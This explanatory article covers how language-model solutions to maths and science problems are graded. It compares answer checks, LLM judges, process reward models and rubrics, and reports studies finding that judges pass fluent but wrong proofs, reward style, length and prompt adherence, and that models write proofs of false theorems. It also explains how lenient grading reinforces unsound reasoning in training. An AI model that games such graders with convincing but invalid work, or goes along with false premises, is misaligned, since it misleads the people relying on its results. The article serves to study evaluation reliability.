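# Judging how reasoning reads versus checking its answer: grading maths and science when the right answer is known

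## What can a grader look at, and what does each kind of grade measure?

Developers test how well a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, does maths and science by giving it problems and grading its solutions. A solution is usually a derivation followed by a final answer. For many problems the right answer is already known, and a short program can compare it with the model's. Often, though, a second language model reads the solution and some grading instructions, then returns a score, perhaps for how logical the argument looks or how closely the response follows the prompt. These grades measure different things, so a solution can score well on one and badly on another. Developers use the grades in benchmark tables that compare models and in training, where a grade makes some kinds of solution more likely and others less.

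### Two solutions

Take four positive numbers w, x, y and z, and look for the largest possible value of

(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²).

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model that assumed w = x = y = z and arrived at 3/4. The write-up was tidy, with plausible inequalities and consistent conditions for equality. But 3/4 is wrong, as a pocket calculator can confirm. With w = z = 0.618 and x = y = 1, the numerator is 2.236 and the denominator is about 2.764, which gives 0.809, larger than 3/4.

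That is the maximum, exactly (1 + √5)/4. For any positive number a, the product wx is at most (aw² + x²/a)/2, because the difference between them is half of a square. Likewise, yz is at most (az² + y²/a)/2, and xy is at most (x² + y²)/2. Adding the three bounds shows that the numerator is at most (a/2)(w² + z²) + ½(1 + 1/a)(x² + y²). If a = (1 + √5)/2, then a = 1 + 1/a, so both coefficients equal a/2, which is (1 + √5)/4. Setting a = 1 instead gives the textbook inequality, where equality holds when all four numbers are equal, which is probably why 3/4 looks so natural. The assumption fails because x and y each appear in two products, while w and z each appear in only one.

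The other example reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 on the top and bottom. The answer is right, but no rule of arithmetic permits the cancellation, because digits are not factors. The same move turns 26/63, which is about 0.41, into 2/3. Apart from trivial cases, it works for only four two-digit fractions below one. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses this example to illustrate "numerical coincidence", one of six unsound routes by which a model reached right answers. Such cases were not rare.

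A program that compares final answers fails the 3/4 solution and passes the 16/64 one. It grades both answers correctly but does not check the working above them.

A judge of prompt adherence checks how closely a response does what the prompt asked, whether or not its content is true, so it passes both. One response offers a number as the requested maximum, and the other gives a reduced fraction, as requested. AWS's documentation page *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* includes the instructions that a commercial grading service gives to judges like this. The instructions for grading instruction-following tell the judge to consider only the explicit requests in the prompt being answered and not to assess factual accuracy.

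A coherence judge's grade is harder to predict. Under the AWS prompt for logical coherence, the judge assesses how the response arrives at its answer, "not whether the answer itself is correct", and evaluates the argument "as if the premises were true". The judge could treat the equality of the four numbers as a premise, in which case everything after it follows and the 3/4 solution earns full marks. It could also treat assuming equality as a logical leap, which the prompt lists as a fault. The instructions are clearer about 16/64, since they penalise a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning, though the judge may not notice the flaw.

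A grader that works line by line should fail both solutions, one at the line that sets the four numbers equal and the other at the cancellation. In practice, the faulty line in the 3/4 solution is easy to accept, and Rezaei Ravari and colleagues found that a model trained to score individual steps still rated that solution highly.

### What gets graded, and what does the grading

Ground truth is a known correct answer, or a mechanical test of correctness, that does not depend on the grader's opinion. The number (1 + √5)/4 is ground truth for the maximisation problem. A test suite can serve as ground truth for code, and a proof-checking program can for a formal proof.

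An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade another model's output. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the judge's output as a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge usually scores one response on a scale such as 1 to 10, picks the better of two, or scores a response against a reference in its prompt (the known answer or a model solution).

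Without a reference answer, a judge asked whether 3/4 is correct has to solve the problem itself or go by appearances. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compared judges with and without references on tasks that have no checkable answer. Average agreement between pairs of judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4% when they had a reference. Judges can agree and still be wrong, but accuracy also rose. Averaged over 11 judges, it was 72.3% with a baseline prompt that used no reference and 77.7% with one of the paper's reference-based prompts. These figures are only a rough guide to what a reference does in mathematics, where answers can be checked.

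Commercial services let the customer choose what the grader looks at. AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* lists correctness, logical coherence and following instructions as separate metrics, and a reference response is optional for correctness. The AWS prompt for judging correctness without ground truth still refers to a reference response that the candidate should match, even though the template has no slot for one.

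Outcome grading scores only whether the final answer is right. Process grading scores the steps of the derivation. Hybrid grading is any rule that combines an answer check with a grade for the reasoning, such as passing a solution only if both the answer and the reasoning pass. These terms describe what gets graded, and either a judge or a program can grade outcomes or steps. For example, the AWS correctness prompt with ground truth has a judge grade the outcome, because it counts a response as correct if it aligns with the known answer, even when explanations are missing. That judge would pass a solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. A proof checker is a program that grades every step.

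Two common tools for grading reasoning are process reward models and rubrics. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution. In practice, it is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs a number, according to Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. A rubric is a list of points, general or written for one problem, against which a grader scores a solution. A rubric for the maximisation problem might give a point for showing that the bound can be reached and deduct one for assuming the variables are equal.

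The distinction between coherence and validity causes the most trouble. Coherence is how well each step seems to follow from the last, and validity is whether every step does follow from the problem and the earlier steps. Usage varies, and Lee and Hockenmaier define coherence more narrowly, as whether the earlier steps supply what a step needs. In their sense, "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing earlier explains the 42. They note that deleting a line from a correct derivation can leave the next line incoherent but still valid, because a reader could deduce the missing part. They also consider coherence the more subjective of the two. The 3/4 solution, by contrast, reads smoothly but contains a false step.

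In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call reasoning valid only if its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They recommend checking this mechanically where possible, such as by redoing the arithmetic, and falling back on rubric-based judging, which gives weaker evidence, where it is not. They distinguish validity from faithfulness, which is whether the written steps reflect what the model relied on to get its answer. A model may recall an answer and then write a derivation to fit it, and a grader sees only the text. One test of faithfulness is to change a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes.

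### Right and wrong, sound and unsound

Answer and reasoning can each be good or bad, which makes four cases.

| | Reasoning sound | Reasoning unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | (1 + √5)/4 from the weighted inequality | 1/4 from cancelling the sixes |
| **Answer wrong** | 0.809 derived correctly, then miscopied as 0.890 | 3/4 from assuming four equal numbers |

The lower left cell is nearly empty, because if every step follows from the problem, including the last, the answer is right. The few solutions in it are mostly ones with copying errors or correct ones that a faulty answer key marks wrong.

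An answer check separates right answers from wrong ones (the rows) but not sound reasoning from unsound (the columns), so it gives the weighted inequality and the cancelled sixes the same mark. A prompt-adherence judge can pass solutions in all four cells. A coherence judge sorts by how sound the reasoning looks, so it groups the more fluent unsound solutions with the sound ones, whatever their answers. An accurate step grader separates sound reasoning from unsound, but it groups 1/4 and 3/4 together as unsound, so a developer can't use it alone to measure how often the model gets the right answer.

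Two rates describe a grader's mistakes. The false pass rate, f, is the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts. The false fail rate is the share of right solutions that it rejects. The true pass rate, s, is the share of right solutions that it accepts, or one minus the false fail rate. Suppose a model writes 60 right solutions and 40 wrong ones, and a grader accepts 57 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Then the false fail rate is 3/60, or 5%, s is 95%, and f is 10/40, or 25%. The grader judges 87 of the 100 solutions correctly, even though it accepts a quarter of the wrong ones.

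Both rates depend on what counts as right. For a problem with a known answer, the standard is normally the answer, and for a proof it has to be the derivation. Papers use different standards, which can mislead readers. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* uses "false positive" to mean a right answer reached by unsound reasoning. An answer check that passes such a solution makes no mistake by its own standard.

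### How a grade becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces output, a grader scores it, and an update to the model makes high-scoring output more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), the score comes from a mechanical check, usually of the final answer, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. The check replaces human raters or a model trained to predict their preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) calls RLVR a standard way to train models on reasoning tasks. A widely used version compares solutions within a group. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 solutions to each question and checked each final answer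 against ground truth, without constraining the reasoning. Each solution's advantage was its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer gets a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the solutions above the average and lowers that of the rest. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the answer check supplies no signal for that question. The calculation is the same when the reward comes from another kind of grader. Training with an answer check reinforces digit-cancelling whenever it happens to give 1/4, while training with a coherence judge that passes the 3/4 solution can reinforce the assumption that all the variables are equal.

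### Why use a judge when the answer is known?

Cost is the most common reason given for using model judges. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes them as a scalable and cheaper alternative to human graders, and to older automatic metrics that often miss meaning and coherence. A judge does cost less than having a mathematician read thousands of derivations, but an answer check is cheaper still, so cost is not a reason to choose a judge over an answer check.

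A better reason is that the same answer can be written in different forms. For example, (1 + √5)/4, half the golden ratio and cos 36° are the same number, but a program that compares strings would accept only the form in its key. DeepSeek-AI dealt with this by requiring the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that rules could check it. The AWS correctness prompt instead lets the judge accept an answer that differs from the reference if the essential points are there. The judge then only has to compare two answers, which is a much smaller task than assessing a derivation.

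An answer check gives no partial credit. A solver who sets up the weighted inequality but slips when solving for *a* has got further than one who assumes equality, yet both get zero. The AWS correctness scale has a middle grade for partially correct responses, and the rubric method in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* marks each solution from 0 to 10. Partial credit is also useful in training, since Rezaei Ravari and colleagues expect many hard problems to allow structured progress even when the final answer is wrong.

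Some people want to know about the reasoning for its own sake. Nwadike and colleagues argue that final-answer accuracy does little to diagnose a model, because memory, association and real search can all produce the same answer. They add that a bad step can do harm even when the answer is right, if a student learns from the derivation or a software agent acts on it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback, counted errors in the final answer separately from errors in the steps. As a rule of thumb, it suggests outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for other tasks. Whether the answer is a complete measure depends on what the grader needs to know. The value of 16/64 is enough for someone who just needs the number, but a teacher deciding whether a pupil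 can reduce fractions also needs to see the steps.

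## Do LLM judges pass fluent but wrong derivations, and why?

LLM judges often can't tell a sound derivation from one that only reads well. In the tests below, the false pass rate ranged from about 5% to about 75%, depending on the judge, the problems and what the markers counted as wrong. Proofs are useful for measuring this rate because they have no final number that a judge could check instead of reading the argument.

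### University proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected 272 late undergraduate and early graduate proof problems from textbooks and qualifying exams. The problems cover ten fields, from differential equations to graph theory. GPT-5 Pro, o3-deep-research, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 each attempted every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs in total. Forty-eight experts in mathematics and theoretical computer science spent over 1,000 hours marking them. Where possible, two experts marked the same problem independently, and a third settled any disagreement. They could give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and any complete proof earned full marks even if it took an unusual route. A proof passed if it got at least 0.9, the mark for a proof that was complete apart from a small oversight.

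Seven judge models then marked the same proofs on the same scale. Each prompt included a rubric for the problem, often with an outline of the expected argument. It told the judge to be a "strict academic evaluator" and to return only a mark. A second prompt asked for the reasons for the mark.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the judges with them.

| Judge | Proofs passed | False pass rate | False fail rate | Agreement with experts on pass or fail |
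|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 8.7% | 82% |

Gonzalez and colleagues report the first two columns of figures and DeepSeek-V3's false fail rate. The other figures are calculated using the formula for the share of proofs that a judge passes, 0.677s + 0.323f, where s and f are its true and false pass rates. For Llama 4 Maverick, 0.902 = 0.677s + 0.323 × 0.748, so s is 97.5% and the false fail rate is 2.5%.

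Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, hardly ever failed a correct proof, but it passed three out of four wrong ones. It agreed with the experts 74% of the time, only slightly more than the 67.7% that a judge would get by passing every proof. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate came closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It wrongly passed 12.8% of all the proofs and wrongly failed 8.3%. GPT-5.2 Pro, the most accurate of the seven judges, still passed nearly two in five of the wrong proofs.

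Gonzalez and colleagues compare this pattern with the "agreeableness bias" that Jain and colleagues described in 2025. Jain's judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs and rejected fewer than 25% of incorrect ones, and Llama 4 Maverick's rates are almost the same. Gonzalez and colleagues don't describe the outputs Jain's judges read when they make the comparison, so it is better to treat it as a parallel than as further evidence about proofs.

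The judges inflated marks most in combinatorics. On average, Llama 4 Maverick marked proofs there 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max marked them 0.30 higher. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorial arguments for looking rigorous. The solvers also did badly in combinatorics, which may explain part of the inflation. The experts passed 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's combinatorics proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's, but all of Claude's proofs in differential equations. A judge can only inflate the mark of a proof that falls short, so the same false pass rate produces more inflation in a field with more bad proofs. The average marks don't show how much each explanation contributes.

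More direct evidence that appearance matters comes from Gonzalez and colleagues, who measured the density of symbols and commands in each proof's LaTeX, the mathematical typesetting language the solvers used. Marks from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick rose with this density, with correlations of 0.169 and 0.157. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks did not (−0.036), even though they tracked the experts' marks better than any other judge's, so dense notation is probably not a sign of a better proof. The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.169 accounts for about 3% of the variation in marks.

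A stricter rubric, which told the judges to penalise advanced theorems used without derivation, helped only a little. It lowered the false pass rate from 38.0% to 34.4% for GPT-5.2 Pro and from 74.8% to 72.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, but raised DeepSeek-V3's false fail rate from 12.3% to 16.1%. The experts marked only to the original rubric, so some of the extra fails may come from judges correctly following an instruction the experts were not given. The same judges were still lenient when asked for a pass or fail instead of a mark. Bias towards a judge's own model family also explains little of the leniency. After controlling for the experts' marks, the largest bonus any judge gave its own family was 0.033, from Gemini.

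### What counts as a wrong proof

In the false pass rates above, every proof that an expert marked below 0.9 counts as wrong, and many of those proofs are near-misses. Under the rubric, a proof with one small, isolated error gets 0.75, and one with an oversight, such as an unexplained fact, gets 0.9. The two are hard to tell apart. One expert gave 0.75 to a Gemini proof in field theory because it didn't justify why a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged, and said it needed "small improvements". A judge that gave the same proof 0.9 would have added to the false pass rate. Another expert gave the same mark of 0.75 to an attempt at an impossible construction, and wrote "the solution is wrong".

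The gap in average marks is smaller. The experts averaged 0.795, GPT-5.2 Pro 0.830 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.901. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that the experts failed, but its marks were only 0.035 higher than theirs on average. That would make sense if many of its false passes came from marks slightly above the experts', just enough to cross the 0.9 threshold.

Other cases were clear-cut. One graph theory problem concerns the dual of a plane graph (a graph drawn without crossings), which has a vertex for each face of the drawing and an edge crossing each original edge. The dual has as many faces as the original has vertices only if the original is connected. Two separate triangles, for example, have six vertices, but their dual has five faces. All five solvers ignored this condition, and the expert gave each proof 0.5. A Claude judge gave one of the proofs 0.9 and called it well structured.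 Nearly every judge also gave 0.9 to proofs of a false algebra statement.

The pool of bad proofs also includes some empty submissions from solvers that timed out. Judges can easily reject these, so they lower the measured false pass rate slightly, whereas the near-misses raise it.

### Students' exam answers

Judges have trouble with human solutions too. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave four judges 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems, on topics such as trigonometric functions and sequences. The judges saw a reference solution and a mark scheme for each step, and reasoned before giving a mark. This should be much easier than judging without an answer key.

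Even so, no judge matched the expert's mark exactly on more than 38% of the answers. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was off by two marks or more on 26.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was off by that much on 48.7%. Ambiguity in the mark scheme is a poor explanation for these errors, because a second person who re-marked 50 of the answers agreed exactly with the first on 82% and never differed by two marks or more.

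These figures mix generous and harsh marks, so they can't give a false pass rate, but the cases studied in detail tend towards generosity. Mao's team examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by two marks or more. In 26, the disagreement was over how many marks to deduct for an error, often because the judge gave credit for later work that depended on it. In 20, the judge was too lenient about a gap in the logic, such as a missing condition. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting.

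One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The expert gave the answer 2 marks out of 14 because everything afterwards was about the wrong function. Gemini identified the same mistake but gave 11, on the grounds that the later steps were sensible given the error. Another student wrote "By the Law of Cosines, a = b = c = 3" with no supporting algebra. Gemini gave full marks, treating the algebra as done, while the expert gave 9 out of 14. The student had the triangle's area right, so the disagreement was about how much working an exam should require.

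The same judges did better on 224 answers that language models wrote in the persona of a student. Gemini's rate of exact agreement rose from 37.7% to 67.6%, and its rate of large errors fell from 28.7% to 12.8%. The better figures are relevant to a benchmark of AI systems, where the judge reads text written by models, but a school that wants to automate its marking should expect the worse ones.

It is less clear why students' answers are harder to mark. Untidy presentation seems to play a small part. Mao and colleagues had 72 badly marked answers rewritten in a standard format, and 88.9% of them still got marks that were off by two or more. The students' faulty steps were also much harder for a small language model to predict than the models' were, which fits the idea that the reasoning was unfamiliar to the judges but doesn't establish that unfamiliarity caused the marking errors. Telling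 the judge to verify the work before marking increased large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%.

### Noticing an error and passing it anyway

Gemini's 11 out of 14 is an example of a common failure. The judge described the mistake correctly but took only a few marks off for it. Gonzalez and colleagues saw the same thing when they let judges write a critique along with the mark. The judges often identified serious flaws in proofs that they then passed or marked too generously. On a problem that asked for a function with a certain property, GPT-5.2 Pro explained that the proposed function could not have that property, but gave half marks for partial progress.

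A fair marker might well give partial credit to a proof with a broken step, but this causes a problem when a developer uses the mark to decide whether the proof passes. If the judge makes only a modest deduction for the broken step, the total can stay above the pass mark even though the conclusion no longer follows. Making the judge better at mathematics would not fix this, because it has already found the error and needs a rule for how heavily to weigh it.

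### Good writing and stronger models

Judges miss other errors, and one suspected reason is that they respond to the writing. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, tested this on problems with known answers. A judge read two solutions to the same problem and decided whether both, one or neither was right. The problems came from collections of grade-school word problems, multiple-choice quantitative questions and competition mathematics. The solvers and judges were open models, and every judge saw each pair in both orders to even out any preference for the solution listed first.

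When exactly one of the two models' answers was right, judges usually picked it if it came from the stronger model, with accuracy close to 100% in some pairings. When it came from the weaker model, accuracy was often below 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The bias toward the stronger model's answer grew with the difference in the models' ability. Stephan and colleagues think that stronger models write more convincingly and that this misleads the judges.

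Another possible explanation is that the judge makes the same mistake as the stronger model when it works through the problem, and so prefers that model's answer. A problem that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right probably contains something that misleads strong models, and it may mislead the judge too. The low accuracy is consistent with either explanation.

To test more directly whether style influences the judges, Stephan's team trained simple classifiers to predict their verdicts. One kind used only sequences of parts of speech, such as noun-verb-adjective, which contain almost no mathematics. It still predicted about 70% of the verdicts of the four largest judges. Classifiers that used word frequencies reached up to 76%. These numbers probably overstate the influence of style, because a classifier can get many verdicts right by guessing the most common one, and because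 better solutions may also have a recognisable style. But it would be odd for parts of speech to predict so many verdicts if the judges were deciding entirely on the mathematics.

A judge's bias towards the stronger model can help when the goal is to find which of two models is more accurate overall. When Stephan and colleagues counted which model each judge chose more often, the large judges picked the more accurate one every time. But the same bias can be damaging when someone needs to know whether a particular solution is right. For that purpose, it was generally better to have the judge solve the problem too and take a majority vote over its answer and the two models' answers.

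### Steps that look plausible

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) planted errors in 450 solutions to competition problems to test whether judges check the steps they read. Human annotators had approved every step of the original solutions. A language model then rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it looked reasonable but broke the logic. A typical change turned "add 19x" into "subtract 19x". Three judges read each solution up to the planted step and decided whether that step followed.

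The judges did fairly well. GPT-4.1 accepted 17.3% of the planted steps, o4-mini 8.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 5.3%, although DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 29.6% of the genuine steps. All three false pass rates are far below those for university proofs, largely because the judge knew which step to examine and could often catch a swapped sign or number by comparing the step with the lines above.

The 36 planted steps that o4-mini accepted had a lower density of mathematical symbols than the ones it caught (0.139 against 0.235) and more procedural words such as "let" and "substitute". A judge can check explicit quantities by calculating, but it may accept a wordy step because it sounds right. Mittal and Arike note that o4-mini explained its wrong acceptances with phrases like "a valid next step", and they take this as a sign that it judged plausibility without checking the step. That is weak evidence,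 since any judge that accepts a step will call it valid. The difference in symbol density is more persuasive, though it is based on only 36 accepted steps.

Judges also penalized missing steps too little. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked for a completeness score from 0 to 4. With 70% gone, the judges' average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1, which was given the deleted steps, produced a reference score of about 2.2, but that is one model's opinion and not a human standard.

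The judges became overcritical instead of lenient when they were given the whole solution and asked to find the faulty step. They caught 88% to 94% of the planted errors but identified the right step in only 56% to 68% of cases. They also reported a fault in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 11.4% of genuine steps in the narrower test, but 54.9% of error-free solutions in this one. Longer text offers more chances for a false alarm, which accounts for some of the increase. Even so, asking judges to find the mistake makes them less lenient and leads them to reject a lot of sound work.

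### Problems that the judge can't solve

Judges that solve the problem themselves become less reliable as problems get harder. Llama 3.1 70B, the best overall of the judges Stephan's team tested, gave the right verdict on 90% of pairs of solutions to grade-school problems, 74% for the multiple-choice questions and 61% for competition mathematics. Harder problems also produce more pairs in which both solutions are wrong, and judges found those pairs the most difficult. When both solutions were right, the four largest judges recognised it over 95% of the time.

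*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on research-level problems written by mathematics faculty. For each original problem, the researchers assembled nine solutions by language models, four right and five wrong, after people had checked both the answers and the derivations. Each judge marked every solution 64 times on a scale of 1 to 10, without a reference. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was best at separating right solutions from wrong ones. It ranked a right solution above a wrong one about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

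Son's team also had each model attempt every problem 64 times and used the failure rate as a measure of difficulty. On problems that a model usually solved, it gave right solutions much higher marks than wrong ones. This gap shrank sharply as the failure rate rose, but it stayed above zero even for problems that the model almost never solved. Judges can therefore partly tell right solutions from wrong ones on problems they can rarely solve, but their marks are much less informative on these problems, where a developer would most want a judge.

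A follow-up test with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B fits this. The model scored correct solutions higher than incorrect ones 69% of the time on contest problems, but only 51% and 49% on two collections built from research papers. Other models labelled those two collections, so their results deserve less weight than the result based on human labels.

The faculty experts often wrote terse solutions, sometimes giving just the main idea and a pointer to a known result. On 51% of the problems, GPT-OSS-120B failed to score the expert's own solution above the average wrong one. Son and colleagues attribute this to judges preferring long, conventionally formatted answers. Judges may rely on length and format when they can't follow the mathematics.

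To see which faults GPT-OSS-120B was overlooking, they examined 112 wrong solutions that it had marked above average. Eighty skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and 77 contained plainly incorrect reasoning, so at least 45 had both faults. Thirty-five relied on a named result without stating it properly or deriving it. One solution claimed that any tree on the points 1 to n comes from a tree on the points 1 to n − 1 by adding the last point in one of two ways. Both ways leave the last point with one or two neighbours, but it can have more. For example, if points 1, 2 and 3 are each joined to point 4, then point 4 has three neighbours.

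The researchers chose these 112 wrong solutions because the judge rated them highly and their own method did not, so the set is not a random sample of the judge's mistakes. The method gives a solution to a model as a worked example and measures how well the model then does on related problems with known answers. A solution with missing steps is a poor example to learn from, so the selection may have favoured solutions that skip steps.

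### Where judges match people

The best evidence that LLM judges can tell right proofs from wrong ones comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). The corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 competition problems, about 84% of them at high-school level. Thirteen people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked the proofs right or wrong. GPT-5's verdicts matched theirs 90.8% of the time. On the tenth of the corpus that two people marked, they agreed with each other 90.4% of the time, so GPT-5 agreed with a person about as often as another person did.

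That agreement rate implies that the markers are quite accurate. If each person errs independently at a rate p, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5%. If GPT-5's errors are also independent of the markers', the same reasoning gives it an error rate of about 5%. Independence is doubtful, though, because a model may well miss the same subtle flaw as a person, and then they agree on a wrong verdict. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements between people came from errors that one of them had overlooked, so the markers did miss some flaws.

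On university proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts only 82% of the time. Accuracy depends on the mix of right and wrong proofs, so false pass rates make a fairer comparison. The figures above don't include GPT-5's false pass rate, but we can use them to estimate an upper limit. About 57% of the proofs in the corpus are wrong. If GPT-5 judged a similar mix, and its 9.2% error rate came entirely from passing wrong proofs, its false pass rate would be 0.092/0.57, or about 16%. That worst case is less than half of GPT-5.2 Pro's 38.0%.

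GPT-5.2 Pro is the later model, so weaker judging ability is an unlikely explanation. The definition of a wrong proof is a better explanation. The olympiad markers could mark a proof only as correct or wrong, and their guidelines listed the omissions a correct proof could contain, to prevent overly strict marking. The field theory proof that got 0.75 for an unexplained step might well have passed under those rules. If many of GPT-5.2 Pro's false passes were for nearly correct proofs, they would be correct verdicts under a more forgiving standard.

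The mathematics also differs. Competition problems are carefully worded and mostly rely on elementary tools. A university proof can fail because of an unstated background condition, such as the graph being connected, and a judge can read every line without seeing anything false. This difference may matter as much as the marking standard, but nobody has yet separated the two by having the same judges mark both sets of proofs to one standard.

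After several hundred proofs, the olympiad markers began to see a list of possible flaws generated by o4-mini, without a verdict. This might have made their verdicts agree more often with the models'. Dekoninck's team found no significant difference in how often o4-mini's verdicts agreed with the markers' before and after the change.

Judges can also be too harsh. In complex analysis, the average marks that DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 gave university proofs were 0.14 and 0.15 below the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues think that experts accept unstated steps in routine contour integrals, while judges penalise them. The gap may rest on a small sample, since only six of the 214 problems in one of their breakdowns were in complex analysis. It still fits the broader evidence that judges respond more to what is written than to whether the argument is sound, because they deduct marks for leaving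 out a routine step and may not deduct them for confidently stating a false one.

All of these judges are older than the strongest models of late 2026, whose error rates may be lower. Training can also produce a better judge without a larger or newer model. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, on their human-marked proofs, and it reached 88.1% accuracy, less than three points behind GPT-5.

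## What gets rewarded when the criterion is coherence or following the prompt?

A judge can pass a wrong solution because it looked for errors and missed one, or because its grading criterion didn't include mathematical correctness. A more capable judge will miss fewer errors, but greater capability doesn't change the criterion. Even a perfect judge of prompt adherence would pass the 3/4 solution to the maximisation problem.

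In practice the two failures occur together. Gonzalez and colleagues gave their judges rubrics about correctness, but some of the marks seem to reward presentation or following the prompt.

### Marks for doing as asked

When a solver timed out, its submission sometimes contained only a restatement of the problem and an error message. The experts gave these submissions 0. GPT-5.2 Pro, the most accurate of the seven judges, gave one of them 0.25 and another 0.5, and explained the 0.5 as credit for "including the correct problem context and formatting". That is higher than the 0.25 the experts gave a real attempt with a large early mistake.

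Other submissions proved the wrong theorem. For a problem about minimum spanning trees (the cheapest sets of edges that connect all the vertices of a graph), DeepSeek-Prover-V2 submitted an argument that an invented problem called "12Partition" is computationally hard. For a problem about Venn diagrams, a solver submitted a proof about the shortest cycles in infinitely connected graphs. GPT-5.2 Pro noted that both were unrelated to the question but gave each 0.25 for being coherent. The general rubric lists proving a different statement as grounds for a 0, so the judge was adding a criterion to the rubric.

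None of these marks reaches the pass mark of 0.9, so they raise a solver's average but not its pass rate. False statements in the problem set distorted the grading more. One algebra problem asked for a proof of something untrue, and some solvers claimed in their proofs that K[x,y], the ring of polynomials in two variables, is a principal ideal domain, meaning that each of its ideals is generated by a single polynomial. The ideal generated by x and y is a counterexample, because a single generator would have to divide both x and y, and only nonzero constants do, which generate the whole ring. An expert gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof 0, but nearly every judge gave 0.9 to proofs of the false statement, and GPT-5.2 Pro called the argument "mathematically sound and well-structured".

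The spanning-tree problem was also faulty. It asked for a proof that a graph has only one minimum spanning tree if and only if two properties both hold, but one direction is false. A solver lost marks for giving a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 called the counterexample valid but gave 0.75, because the solution refuted the statement instead of proving it. Gemini 3.0 Pro deducted marks for the same reason, giving 0.9, though it rated the solver's insight above the insight in the problem itself.

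Gonzalez and colleagues present this as judges penalising a submission for being right, but an expert gave GPT-5 Pro's submission only 0.25. The expert wrote that it recognised the false statement but "then proved a wrong fact", namely that the second property alone is equivalent to having a unique tree. DeepSeek-V3 had praised that same claim. If the judges and the expert were reading the same submission, as their descriptions suggest, the judges marked it too high, deducted for the wrong reason and missed the real error.

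People can also mark a faulty question badly. On another algebra problem, an expert scored GPT-5 Pro's solution 0 and commented, "Solution states the claim is false". The expert also gave three other solvers 0, commenting that something was wrong with the problem statement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.5.

The judges' explanations also need some caution, because in the main test the judges gave each mark before explaining it and may have rationalised it afterwards. The marks are still wrong, even if the explanations don't show how the judges reached them.

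### Proofs of false theorems

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, measured how often models go along with a false prompt. They collected more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5-mini use each solution to write a plausible but false version of the problem. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined the false statements and removed the meaningless or obvious ones. Of the 501 that remained, 318 came from proof problems and 183 from problems with a final answer. A second reviewer checked 100 of these and flagged three, including one that may be true.

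One false statement is that the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with corners at (0,0), (10,0), (10,10), (0,10), (3,4) and (6,2), and no crossing sides, differ by 40. Joining the corners in the order (0,0), (6,2), (3,4), (10,0), (10,10), (0,10) gives an area of 89, and the order (0,0), (10,0), (10,10), (6,2), (0,10), (3,4) gives 45, so the difference is at least 44.

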